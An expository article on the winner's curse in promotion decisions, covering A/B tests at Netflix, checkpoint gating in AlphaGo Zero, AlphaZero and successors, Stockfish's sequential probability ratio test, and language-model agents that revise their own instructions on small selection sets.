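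The method matters most when a company makes decisions with a proxy, a metric that responds faster than the one it cares about. A streaming service might use weekly viewing as a proxy for long-term retention. People who watch more also tend to stay longer, so a test group that happens to contain more keen viewers will look better on both metrics. The rise in viewing then seems to signal a real improvement in retention, when both gains came from the same chance assignment of viewers. Chou and colleagues give clickbait as an example of a change that raises engagement without having the desired effect on retention.

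They applied the method to 123 past A/B tests at Netflix and compared three rules:

- launch the version with the largest significant gain on the old proxy;
- launch the version with the largest significant gain on a new proxy;
- launch the version with the largest gain on the new proxy, if either proxy shows a significant gain.

Face-value totals overstated the returns of all three rules and put the third far ahead of the second. With the corrected method, the second and third were about equal, and both beat the old rule. The estimated improvement from the third rule was 33%, with a p-value between 0.07 and 0.09 depending on the number of parts. Netflix adopted the third rule anyway because the potential gain was large and the cost of changing the rule was modest. In effect, Netflix used the empirical success rule to choose a rule that requires significance. Chou and colleagues also tried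 several other rules, so the 33% is probably somewhat too high because of the winner's curse.

### Select, then validate

A company with several variants can first run a screening test that compares them all with a control, then a validation test that compares only the leader with the control. The leader's score in the second test doesn't include the luck that helped it win the first, and the company can still keep the control if the advantage disappears. Berman and Van den Bulte recommend such designs to reduce false discoveries.

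Companies often discard the screening data when they analyse the validation test. Deng, Li and Guo (2014) show how to use data from both stages in *Statistical Inference in Two-Stage Online Controlled Experiments with Treatment Selection and Validation*. Their test statistic is a weighted average of the leader's gains in the two stages. The leader's screening gain is the highest of several, so the usual significance threshold would be too lenient. They simulate many experiments in which no variant has any effect and set the threshold according to how often luck alone produces a high average.

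In simulations with ten equally good variants, the combined test detected a small improvement 81% of the time, compared with about 68% for the validation data alone. It kept the false-positive rate at about 5%. The same users can be in both stages as long as the company assigns them afresh, because the two results are then almost independent. Even for an effect of 10%, which is very large for an online test, the correlation between the results is at most about 0.01.

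To estimate the size of the gain, Deng, Li and Guo subtract the expected inflation from the screening score and then average the result with the validation score. When the two stages are equally precise, even a simple average is more accurate than the validation score alone if the corrected screening estimate has less than three times the validation score's squared error, so the correction doesn't have to be very good to be useful.

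A validation test gives an unbiased estimate only if the company reports the result whatever the outcome. If a feature launches only after a significant result in the second test, the significance filter that van Zwet and Cator describe applies again, and the validated gains of launched features are too high on average. The bias is usually smaller than after a single test, since a variant that won the screening by luck will often fail the second test. But a company that adds up validated gains over a year still needs to shrink them.

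### Holdout groups

Companies can directly estimate the combined effect of all their launches over a period by using a long-run holdout group. They withhold all new features from a small random share of users, perhaps 5%, for several months, then compare those users with everyone else. The winner's curse doesn't inflate this estimate because no launch was selected using this comparison. Like rescoring a system's original version on held-out data, the comparison can reveal a slow decline.

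A holdout also captures effects that individual tests miss. Adding up separate gains assumes that each feature works as well alongside the others as it did alone, but two features may compete for the same clicks. Users may also try a new button out of curiosity and stop after a few weeks. Overlap and fading novelty can therefore push a holdout total below the sum of the individual gains even without the winner's curse.

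The small holdout group limits precision. With a million users and a 5% holdout, the standard error is 2.3 times as large as in an even split. For a conversion rate near 63%, that is about 0.22 points. Such a holdout could confirm a combined gain of one point from ten launches but could not show which of the ten contributed. A larger holdout would be more precise, but it would withhold useful features from more people, and engineers would have to keep the old version working for them.

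## Checkpoint promotion in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In an A/B test, promotion decides what users see. When a program learns a board game by playing against itself, the promoted version also plays the games that later versions train on. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in 2017, promoted a new version only if it beat the current one by a set margin. This rule was meant to keep weak versions from generating the training games. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped the rule later that year and promoted every new version without a test.

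### The 55% gate

AlphaGo Zero's neural network estimates who is winning in a given position and suggests moves. A tree search looks ahead from those suggestions and usually finds better ones. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the winners of the games, which makes the next search stronger.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes three processes that run in parallel. The first trains the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the network, every 1,000 training steps. The second plays each checkpoint against the best network so far for 400 games and promotes it only if it wins more than 55% of them, "to avoid selecting on noise alone". The third uses the best network to play new training games.

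This rule, usually called a gate, controls only which network plays the training games. When a checkpoint fails, training still continues from it, so the next candidate keeps whatever the failed one had learned.

If two networks are equally strong, the number of games one of them wins out of 400 has a standard deviation of 10. A checkpoint needs 221 wins for promotion, about two standard deviations above an even score. The table also converts win rates to Elo, a rating scale on which a player with win rate p is 400·log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points above its opponent.

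| True win rate of the checkpoint | Elo difference | Chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | −14 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 2% |
| 52% | +14 | 11% |
| 55% | +35 | 48% |
| 60% | +70 | 98% |

The gate almost never admits a weaker network, but it turns away nine out of ten that are 14 Elo better.

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 700 checkpoints and 4.9 million training games, or 7,000 games per checkpoint. Testing each checkpoint in a 400-game match adds only about 6% more games. It also delays the use of stronger checkpoints. If every checkpoint is 14 Elo stronger than the one before, a promotion happens after 2.7 checkpoints on average, and the network playing the training games is typically about one checkpoint out of date. That delay is modest if testing doesn't hold up anything else.

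### AlphaZero and the 100–0 result

AlphaZero continually updates a single network and always plays with the latest version (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). This is forced replacement with one candidate. Because it doesn't choose the best of several scores, selection can't inflate the winner's score. In the model of one promotion round, κ is zero for a single candidate, so the true change per round is the proposal bias μ.

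AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero from the three-day run, but the match is weak evidence about the gate's effect. AlphaZero also trained on batches twice as large, and it used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games, while the AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't specify the hardware used for self-play.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) compared the two methods in *ELF OpenGo*, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. They trained one small network with gating and one without, each from scratch for 12 hours. The ungated network beat the gated one by 100 games to 0.

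They attribute this to throughput. In their system, a self-play game took about an hour, while training produced a new model every 10 to 15 minutes. In the gated version, the machines threw away their unfinished games whenever a new network took over, and training waited until the machines had played a set number of new games. In the ungated version, the machines switched to the latest network in the middle of a game. They generated games more than five times as fast, and the number of games per training step rose by about 50%, which helped prevent overfitting.

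So the 100–0 score is evidence against making self-play wait, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the promotion test. AlphaGo Zero's processes ran in parallel, and a team can test checkpoints on separate machines while self-play continues with the incumbent. A cleaner experiment would switch off only the promotion test. Tian and colleagues also compared only one small network of each kind, early in training, when most training steps improve the network and extra games are especially useful.

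### Looser gates

Other developers had to choose between the two designs, usually with far less computing power. Leela Zero, a volunteer reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, kept a strict gate. According to its FAQ, it required 95% confidence in a 55% win rate, using a sequential test that ends a match once the evidence is strong enough. A smaller Go project, described in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), used AlphaGo Zero's 400-game match. It played only 2,000 training games per cycle, so the match added 20% more games.

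Leela Chess Zero, a related chess project, abandoned its 55% gate in March 2018. Linscott (2018), in *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*, announced that new networks would pass unless they measured more than 50 Elo worse than the incumbent, and described this as "always-promote" with a safeguard against large regressions. A contributor called jkiliani explained on the project's forum that a small measured loss could easily be noise, that letting a network play using what it had just learned could help it leave a local optimum sooner, and that a network with a bug would still fail.

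The noise argument holds for the losses in question, because the standard error in a 600-game match without draws is about 14 Elo, so a network that measures 18 Elo worse may well be equally good. But the tolerance applies afresh to each new incumbent, so losses can add up over many promotions. Another user pointed out that three networks had recently passed with losses of 46, 28 and 18 Elo, a total of 92, while the rule had rejected one with a loss of 56.

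KataGo, a later Go program, falls between AlphaGo Zero's stricter gate and AlphaZero's lack of one. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) required a candidate to win at least 100 of 200 games. An equally strong network passes 53% of the time, and one that is 35 Elo weaker passes 9% of the time. Wu calls this gate "fairly lightweight", and the matches used two of the run's 28 graphics processors. Wu measured the contributions of six other KataGo features by removing them one at a time, but did not test the gate this way.

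KataGo's *Selfplay Training*, the project's instructions for running the program, says that training without the gate is faster, saves computing power and "works perfectly fine". It suggests using the gate at first to help with debugging and to confirm that the network is getting stronger. Like Leela Chess Zero's safeguard, the gate is there mainly to catch faults.

### When training helps on average

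Such loose rules can work because of proposal bias. Each training step shifts the network toward the moves chosen by a search that plays better than the network alone, so for much of a run the average checkpoint is an improvement. The best bar for a single round, −μ·e²/s², is then negative.

Suppose the true differences between a checkpoint and the incumbent have a standard deviation of 20 Elo. The table shows the average true change per round when the average checkpoint gains 14 Elo and when it loses 14.

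| Promotion rule | Average checkpoint gains 14 Elo | Average checkpoint loses 14 Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Promote every checkpoint | +14 | −14 |
| At least 100 wins in 200 games | +14 | 0 |
| More than 55% of 400 games | +7 | +0.6 |

When training helps, the 55% threshold loses half of the immediate gain. With 400 games, the best threshold would be about −11 Elo, which means promoting any checkpoint that wins at least 48.5% of them. A 55% threshold would be best only if the average checkpoint were about 46 Elo worse than the incumbent.

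In this example, KataGo's rule gains as much as automatic promotion when training helps and avoids the loss when training does harm. However, the calculation covers only one round, so it exaggerates how much strict gates lose. An improvement that fails the test stays in the network and can pass later.

On the Leela Chess Zero forum, Michel Van den Bergh also argued that the best cutoff depends on how common improvements and regressions are, but doubted that anyone could know those rates accurately, since they were likely to change quickly during training. Strict cutoffs had worked extremely well for conventional chess engines such as Stockfish. But a neural network that had become weaker might still improve with more training, so accepting it might do little harm.

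A bad promotion also does limited damage here because, at 7,000 games per checkpoint, one weak network contributes only 1.4% of a 500,000-game training window before the next checkpoint replaces it. Its games still have real winners, and the search still improves on its suggested moves.

Automatic promotion is riskier once training stops helping. *Minigo* describes a reproduction of AlphaZero that used no gate. *Results*, the team's log of its training runs, records that performance in the fifth run rose sharply after a cut in the learning rate, then lost almost all of that gain. The team spent the rest of that run experimenting with settings, and later restarted from model 173, a relatively strong network from before the stall. Automatic promotion could not keep the incumbent, but people could still go back to an old version. A gate might have kept a stronger network playing the training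 games, though it would not have corrected the overfitting that the team saw in training itself.

### Swings in strength

A checkpoint can be much weaker than its neighbours even when the run is improving overall. In ELF OpenGo's main run, strength varied widely from one checkpoint to another, even against a much weaker network. Smaller training steps did not reduce the swings, although Tian and colleagues had expected them to. The Minigo team also saw very large differences between successive networks, and these seemed to grow as training went on.

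Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, tried to reduce the swings without keeping the incumbent. They first trained a program to play Go on a 9×9 board with automatic promotion. In a second run, they saved ten networks in each generation, matched each against the current network and promoted the best performer. Strength seemed to fluctuate less, but they could not tell whether the program learned any better.

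The SAI project adopted this method with matches of only 50 games. The best of the ten candidates replaces the incumbent even if it wins less than half of its games, because the purpose is to avoid very bad networks (SAI wiki, 2019). This forced replacement reintroduces the winner's curse. If all ten were exactly as strong as the incumbent, the best would win about 61% of its games on average, an apparent gain of 77 Elo. SAI then estimates the chosen network's strength from new matches against several recent networks, so selection does not inflate the estimate.

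### Ratings that rise without progress

Many projects track training by adding up each network's measured lead over the one before it. Tian and colleagues call this self-play Elo and consider it inflated for two reasons. A network's rating rises whenever it beats its immediate predecessor, even if it has become worse against older networks. The total also depends on how often the team compares networks. Comparing ELF OpenGo's networks every 25,000 training steps gave a higher final rating than comparing the same networks every 50,000.

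They also used Nash averaging, which requires matches between all pairs of networks. It rates each network against a mixture of opponents chosen so that no single network can beat the mixture on average. This rating showed declines in strength, particularly between steps 300,000 and 400,000, that did not appear in the self-play Elo ratings.

A gate also inflates ratings if the project uses the same match to promote a network and to rate it, as Van den Bergh warned on the forum. A network that is only as strong as the current best but passes AlphaGo Zero's gate wins about 56% of its games on average, which looks like a gain of 42 Elo. In a run of 700 checkpoints with no real progress, about 14 would pass, and the rating would climb by almost 600 points.

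Something similar may have happened to Leela Zero. In *LZ's progression*, a forum user named And reported that extensive tests put the true gain at only about 5 Elo per promoted network after the 174th, even though the gate was set at 35 Elo. A network that is 5 Elo better has about a 4% chance of passing the gate by scoring at least 55% in a 400-game match. A project that tests many such candidates will promote some of them, and each will appear to have gained at least 35 Elo.

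Adding up small rating differences can also make a network look too weak. On Leela Chess Zero's rating graph, network 92 was 130 Elo below network 83, but it came out 20 Elo ahead when the two played each other. Van den Bergh suspected that the matches repeated a few openings, which changed over time, so their results could not be added together. For the same reason, the graph could not be used to determine whether the looser gate had slowed the project down, as one critic believed.

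### Choosing the final checkpoint

The best network to train with isn't necessarily the best one to release. Tian and colleagues always used the latest network for self-play, but after 1.5 million training steps they used matches between checkpoints to choose their final model, which came from step 1.29 million. This avoids a gate during training but still allows an earlier version to be chosen at the end.

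Developers of language models face the same choice. They can release the last checkpoint, the one with the highest benchmark score, or an average of several checkpoints. Suppose the true accuracies of ten late checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and each benchmark score has an independent error of one point. On average, the top scorer will appear 1.7 points better than the average checkpoint but will be only about 0.3 points better. If training still adds 0.1 points per checkpoint, the last one is 0.45 points better than the average of the ten, so taking it untested is better. If training has levelled off, the benchmark is worth using, and if the model is overfitting, taking the last checkpoint could be a serious mistake.

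Averaging combines the networks' weights, not their scores. KataGo builds each candidate this way from recent snapshots, counting older ones less. Wu adapted the method from a 2018 paper by Izmailov and colleagues, who found that averaged weights performed better on new data. Random differences between snapshots partly cancel, so averaging can smooth out swings without a contest between checkpoints. Wu did not test how much averaging contributed to KataGo, and a language-model team would still need to check that the averaged model works well. But if the team compares that model only with the last checkpoint, it chooses between two candidates instead of ten. With the same spread and noise as before, the winner's score would be too high by about 0.5 points on average, compared with 1.4 for the best of ten.

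## Stockfish's test for accepting a change

The strict cutoffs that Van den Bergh praised come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers expect most of their ideas to fail. Anyone can propose a change, and Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, then plays thousands of games between the changed version and the current one. The current version stays unless the change passes two tests in a row.

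According to Stockfish's announcement of version 15, released in 2022, developers had tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about 1.5%. Volunteers' machines had played roughly a billion games in the preceding year. By November 2026, the total since 2013 had passed 10 billion games.

Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes two tests. In the first, each side has 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. A change that passes goes on to a second test with six times as much thinking time. Filtering changes with the short test first saves computing time, since a processor core needs about 30 seconds for a short game and three minutes for a long one, going by the figures in Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*. A change that passes both tests still needs a code review, and maintainers can turn it down if it adds too much complexity.

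### The sequential probability ratio test

A gain of 1 Elo raises the expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to only 50.14%, so detecting it takes many games. AlphaGo Zero's gate always played 400 games, whereas Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which continues until the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the change.

The test compares two hypotheses about the true gain. In the short test, they are that the change adds nothing and that it adds 2 points. As results come in, Fishtest works out how probable they would be under each hypothesis and calculates the log-likelihood ratio:

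LLR = log(probability of the results if the gain is 2 ÷ probability of the results if the gain is 0).

The LLR starts at zero. Good results push it up and bad ones push it down. The change passes if the LLR reaches an upper bound and fails if it reaches a lower one. Both bounds follow from the error rates the project will tolerate. In a forum thread started by Ajedrecista, *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, Van den Bergh gives the formula, which for 5% errors of each kind comes to log(0.95/0.05) = log 19, or about 2.94. So a change passes once its results are 19 times as probable under the higher hypothesis as under the lower one. (The betting-based tests for agents in the next section can also stop at any point.)

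The points are in normalized Elo, which divides the lead in average score by the variability of the results. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the expected length of a test then depends only on the bounds, whatever the share of draws. Fishtest also analyses games in pairs, which saves a lot of computing.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses Stockfish uses:

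| Kind of change | Short test | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to add strength | 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 |
| Meant to simplify the code | −1.75 and 0.25 | −1.75 and 0.25 |

### How often a change passes

The two hypotheses are always 2 points apart, which gives a simple approximation. If the LLR behaves like a random walk with a steady drift, then

odds of passing = 19^(x − m),

where x is the true gain and m is the midpoint between the hypotheses, both in normalized Elo. Each additional point of true gain multiplies the odds by 19.

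Converting normalized Elo to ordinary Elo requires knowing how much the results of real games vary. Next Chess Move, a site that tests each development version of Stockfish, reproduces the results of an accepted change in *Dev Builds » 20251201-1635* (2025). One normalized point was worth about 0.52 ordinary Elo in the short test, which took 52,640 games, and 0.47 in the long test, which took 207,690. The table uses these values and assumes that a change is worth the same number of ordinary Elo points at both speeds. The game counts in the table are averages.

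| True gain | Passes short test | Games in short test | Passes long test | Games in long test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Elo | 5% | 160,000 | 1% | 116,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 Elo | 48% | 261,000 | 21% | 230,000 | 10% |
| 1 Elo | 94% | 167,000 | 86% | 208,000 | 81% |
| 2 Elo | over 99.9% | 62,000 | over 99.9% | 65,000 | over 99.9% |

A fixed-length test with the same error rates as the short test would need about 327,000 games. The sequential test needs half as many for a worthless change and a fifth as many for a change worth 2 Elo. It needs the most games when the true gain lies midway between the two hypotheses.

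Individual tests vary widely in length around these averages. Ajedrecista simulated 10,000 tests on an older Elo scale, with a true gain midway between the hypotheses. They averaged 30,720 games, but the shortest took 1,412 and the longest 300,012. In 27% of the simulations, the new version failed despite scoring above 50%, so keep-if-better would have promoted it. Halving the distance between the hypotheses quadrupled the average length.

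A contributor can also get a worthless change accepted by submitting slightly different versions until one passes by luck. Stockfish's FAQ recommends stopping after four or five tries. With five worthless versions, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes the short test, but only a 0.3% chance that at least one passes both tests.

### The improvements it rejects

This caution makes sense if most proposals are bad. In a thread started by Deberger (2020), *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches*, Van den Bergh wrote that the great majority of submitted changes were at best neutral. In an earlier measurement, their true effects were roughly normally distributed, with a mean of −1 Elo and a standard deviation of 1 Elo. This means the proposal bias μ is −1 and about 16% of changes improve the engine.

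If that distribution still held, about 4% of changes would pass both current tests. Those changes would gain 1.1 Elo on average, and fewer than one in a thousand of them would be harmful. Forced replacement would lose an average of 1 Elo per change. But the tests would also reject three quarters of the real improvements. Most of those are tiny, but together they make up nearly half of the Elo that accepting only the real improvements would gain.

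The rule is stricter than playing strength alone would justify. In a match of 200,000 games, the measurement error e is about 0.37 Elo, so the best threshold for a single round, −μ·e²/s², is 0.14 Elo, but Stockfish's long test requires a measured gain of about 1.1 Elo to pass at that length. The difference is easier to defend as an allowance for added complexity, which the project wants to keep down, according to its guide. This allowance raises the threshold in the same way that switching costs do in an A/B test.

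Contributors can recover small gains by bundling two minor changes that failed with positive or nearly positive scores and testing them together. Two changes each worth half an Elo point have a 10% chance of passing separately. If their effects add up, the bundle has an 81% chance. The guide limits a bundle to two trivial changes, since a positive score in a failed test may have been luck.

The other drawback is the computing time. At the FAQ's rates, the change accepted in December 2025 used about 450 days of a single core's time, 96% of it in the long test. Stockfish's announcement of version 16 mentions tens of thousands of cores, so the whole network could do that work in about an hour, but many tests share the network. Borderline changes need the most games. A change worth half an Elo takes 371,000 games on average across both stages, and the project rejects it nine times out of ten.

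Changes that only make the program faster take far fewer resources to test because developers can measure them more precisely. They can count processor instructions over a few runs, with an error well below 0.1%. Under the guide, a simple speedup of around 0.5% is accepted after checks on several machines, but a more complicated one has to go through the usual games.

### Changes that only have to be harmless

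A simplification, which removes code, makes the program easier to maintain, so it can pass without improving the program as long as it doesn't make it clearly worse. The test's two hypotheses are a loss of 1.75 normalized points and a gain of 0.25, which are known as non-regression bounds.

Under the same assumptions, a simplification with no effect on strength passes both tests 81% of the time. The pass rate falls to 45% for a loss of a quarter of an Elo point, 10% for half a point, and almost zero for a full point. The rule therefore accepts some small losses, which can add up, as they can under Leela Chess Zero's looser gate.

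Bug fixes can use these bounds too, but only after discussion and approval. The maintainers worry that contributors would otherwise make the easier test "their preferred toy".

Other exceptions apply to changes that help more when the engine has longer to think. Developers may be able to test these at three times the usual long time control or on several processor cores. In August 2026 the project adopted a slightly slower neural network because its better evaluation of positions outweighed the lost speed at very long time controls, according to the commit message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026).

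### Do the measured gains add up?

Accepted changes have inflated scores, as van Zwet and Cator's significance filter predicts. A change truly worth 1 Elo that passes the long test appears to gain 1.4 Elo on average, because a lucky run ends the test early with a high score. With Van den Bergh's distribution, the gains measured in the long tests of 100 accepted changes would total about 155 Elo, but the true gains would total about 109.

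Real results show a similar pattern between the two stages. The table gives the measured gains of the December 2025 change and three others. The figures come from two Next Chess Move pages, *Dev Builds » 20240719-0641* (2024) and *Dev Builds » 20250426-1952* (2025), and from a forum's running log, *Stockfish*.

| Accepted change | Short test | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | +2.6 Elo | +1.9 Elo |
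| April 2025 | +1.7 Elo | +1.4 Elo |
| May 2025 | +3.4 Elo | +1.2 Elo |
| December 2025 | +2.2 Elo | +1.1 Elo |

The average falls from 2.5 to 1.4 Elo, probably mainly because differences between versions tend to shrink when both have more time per move. Stockfish's *Useful data* estimates that a 1% speedup adds 2.1 Elo in short games and 1.4 in long ones. The same ratio would reduce 2.5 to about 1.7. The winner's curse could account for the remaining 0.3 or so, but four changes are too few to measure that reliably.

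A better check is to measure all the accepted changes together instead of relying on their individual estimates. Stockfish does this with regression tests, which play the current development version against an earlier release. Like a website's holdout group, these tests use fresh data. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the result will typically be lower than the sum of the individual estimates, because that sum leaves out the failed changes.

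The project does not appear to publish that sum, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Version 15 allows a very rough comparison. It was 36 Elo stronger than version 14, an average of 0.18 Elo for each of the 200 retained changes. Many of the 200 may have been simplifications, but even if only a quarter were meant to add strength, those averaged about 0.7 Elo each, half the gain measured for the four later changes in their long tests.

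A low regression result may also have a cause other than the winner's curse. Fishtest starts its games from a fixed collection of openings, and a change is more likely to pass if it suits them. Its advantage can then shrink when a regression test uses different openings. This is another case of a reused selection set, and playing more games from the same openings would not fix it.

Regression tests are precise enough to track the combined effect of dozens of changes, but not to judge a single one. A forum thread, *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025), quotes a single-core result of 44.8 Elo with a margin of error of 1.3, up from 32 in the previous test. That increase is far too large to be noise, but a single change worth 1 Elo would be smaller than the margin of error.

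### Five accepted changes that made the engine weaker

In January 2020, a regression test showed a loss after Fishtest had adopted new SPRT bounds and developers had accepted five changes that passed as improvements. The new bounds, adopted shortly before, were meant "to increase the chance of catching Elo gainers", according to Stockfish's announcement of version 11. The maintainers tested the removal of each change as a simplification, and all five removals passed. Removing all five together gained about 5 Elo over 7,829 long games. The next regression test was neutral, and the maintainers decided to tighten the bounds. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020) reproduces the record.

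Deberger wondered whether the changes had helped individually but interfered with one another, though the removal tests give little support for this. The gains from removing the changes one at a time add up to 5.3 Elo, close to the 5.1 from removing them all at once, although both totals are uncertain by about 2 Elo and come from tests that passed. Another developer on the thread, lucasart, blamed repeated attempts at the same ideas and short-test bounds that provided "almost no filtering".

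## Language-model agents that rewrite their own instructions

Language-model agents carry out tasks by following written instructions, which they can also revise. They often score each revision on a few dozen test items or fewer, whereas Stockfish's developers may play more than 200,000 games to judge one change. The agents usually follow the keep-if-better rule, so they should reject harmful revisions, but with so few items, luck decides many of the comparisons.

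Hu and Tang studied a simple version of this loop. It starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round, a model sees the current instruction and four items that the agent got wrong, and writes four new versions. The agent tries each version on the selection set, and the best one replaces the current instruction if the agent gets more items right with it. The loop runs for 20 rounds and uses the same selection set throughout.

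The agents in the main study were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, and in most runs the same model wrote the new versions of the instructions. The agents sorted questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset) or bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), or solved school maths problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang held out 600 items per task to estimate true accuracy.

### One useful rewrite, then mostly harmful ones

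In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items, including those the loop rejected. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the candidates in the first round improved on the one-sentence instruction. After that, only 4% to 39% of candidates improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. These figures changed little when a larger model wrote the revisions.

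Forced replacement would do badly with such proposals. In pilot runs of the 1.5B model on TREC, the estimated proposal bias μ was −9.4 points after the first round, and the spread s was 7.1. With 16 selection items and noise in the range Hu and Tang observed, promoting the best of four candidates every round would at first lose about 3 to 5 points a round, though they did not test this rule. Under keep-if-better, loops with 16 items promoted a candidate in only 69 of 640 rounds, and average accuracy did not end more than a point below where it started for any combination of model and task.

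### Measured gains and real gains

Those loops were part of a 336-run study that Hu and Tang planned in writing beforehand. The table shows average results under keep-if-better, with eight runs for each combination. "Excess" is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
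| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but the difference on GSM8K was small enough to be chance. Being able to keep the incumbent therefore protected accuracy fairly well, but the scores still overstated progress. On Banking77, loops with 16 items showed an average gain of 12.5 points when accuracy had actually fallen by 0.6.

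More data did not reduce the share of harmful promotions, which was 28% with 16 items and 33% with 256. This may be because the loops with more data promoted over twice as many candidates, including many that changed little. But the share of promotions that lost at least 1.8 points (about one standard error of the held-out measurement) fell from 19% to 11%.

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B started from one, the first round produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, and later rounds added almost nothing or lost a little. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from a competent instruction that an earlier run had produced. Over eight runs with 16 items, the measured gain on TREC averaged 14.8 points, while the real change was −1.5. On Banking77, the measured gain was 11.7 points and the real change was 0.2. With 256 items, the measured gains were 6.0 and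 3.6 points and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. In practice, the agent more often works well already, and in that case nearly all the progress measured on a small set can be luck.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang found the same problem in two widely available prompt optimizers. GEPA keeps a pool of instructions, has a language model revise them after reading about failures, and returns the one that scores best on a validation set it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions at the start, then searches it with Bayesian optimization. Both can return the original instruction. In these tests, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 evaluations, and each figure is an average of five runs.

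| Optimizer and task | Measured gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Measured gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | +38.8 | +19.2 | +15.9 | +18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | +18.8 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | +6.2 | −0.9 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | +11.2 | +5.8 | +12.1 | +11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | +5.0 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Forced-winner bias inflates the scores that optimizers use to choose between candidate instructions. It does not affect the gains reported in the GEPA paper, which were measured on separate test sets.

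A larger validation set doubled MIPROv2's real gain on TREC but made no difference to GEPA's. MIPROv2 chose from essentially the same instructions in both cases, so it chose better because it measured them more accurately. GEPA splits a fixed number of evaluations between measuring instructions and finding new ones. It could attempt 38 to 45 revisions with 16 validation items but only 3 to 5 with 256, and the extra search seems to have made up for the poorer choices. More attempts also gave more chances for an instruction to score well by luck. When Hu and Tang extended the 16-item TREC runs to 2,250 evaluations, the measured gain rose to 45.0 points, while the real gain was 18.5.

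### Shared error and lock-in

All four candidates in a round share the error in the incumbent's score. If the incumbent got two of 16 items right by chance, every candidate starts 12.5 points behind. In Hu and Tang's runs, this shared error made up roughly half of the variance of the noise, so the best estimate of the winner's true effect treats its lead over the other candidates and the round's average separately:

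μ + A × (winner's lead over the round's average) + B × (round's average − μ),

where A = s²/(s² + e₁²) and B = s²/(s² + e₁² + K·e₂²). Here e₁ is the error particular to each candidate, e₂ is the shared error and K is the number of candidates.

With the pilot figures for TREC (μ = −9.4, s = 7.1) and errors of 6.8 points each, typical for 16 items, A is about 0.52 and B about 0.18. Suppose the four candidates measure 12.5, 6.25, 0 and −6.25 points better than the incumbent. Keep-if-better would promote the winner, which got two more items right than the incumbent. But the winner is 9.4 points above the candidates' average, which is itself 12.5 points above μ, so its expected true effect is −9.4 + 0.52 × 9.4 + 0.18 × 12.5, or about −2.3 points.

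This formula assumes a fresh selection set. If the set is reused, lock-in can make it harder for new candidates to replace the incumbent, much as an overvalued parent does in evolution strategies. In the loops with 16 items, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the last ten. The extra margin a new candidate must overcome is probably less than 13.6 points, because a rewrite of the incumbent may inherit some of its luck on those items.

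The pattern of promotions fits this explanation. With 16 items, the gains of candidates promoted in the first round were overstated by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly what the model predicts. For candidates that replaced an already selected incumbent, the overstatement was 5.2 points, whereas the model predicts 9.7 for a fresh selection set. Hu and Tang also ran three loops on TREC that drew 64 new items each round. These loops made 33 promotions and ended with a real gain of 14.4 points, compared with 16 promotions and a gain of 21.3 points in three loops that reused their items. The comparison is small, and the loops with fresh items also had fewer valid candidates per round, but it suggests that a reused set can protect an agent whose proposals are mostly bad.

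It is less clear whether lock-in blocks good candidates. In the last ten rounds of runs with 256 items, 16% of candidates did better than the incumbent on held-out data, but only 1.7% did better on the selection set. Most of the missed gains were below 1.8 points, so they could be noise in the held-out measurement.

### A betting test for each revision

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes replacing keep-if-better with a stricter test that, like Stockfish's, can stop early. It works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on the candidate:

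1. The agent answers the same item with the incumbent's instruction and with the candidate's.
2. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the item is a tie and the test skips it.
3. On every other item, the gambler bets half of the current money on the candidate. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
4. The candidate replaces the incumbent as soon as the money reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α = 0.05.
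5. If the items run out first, the incumbent stays.

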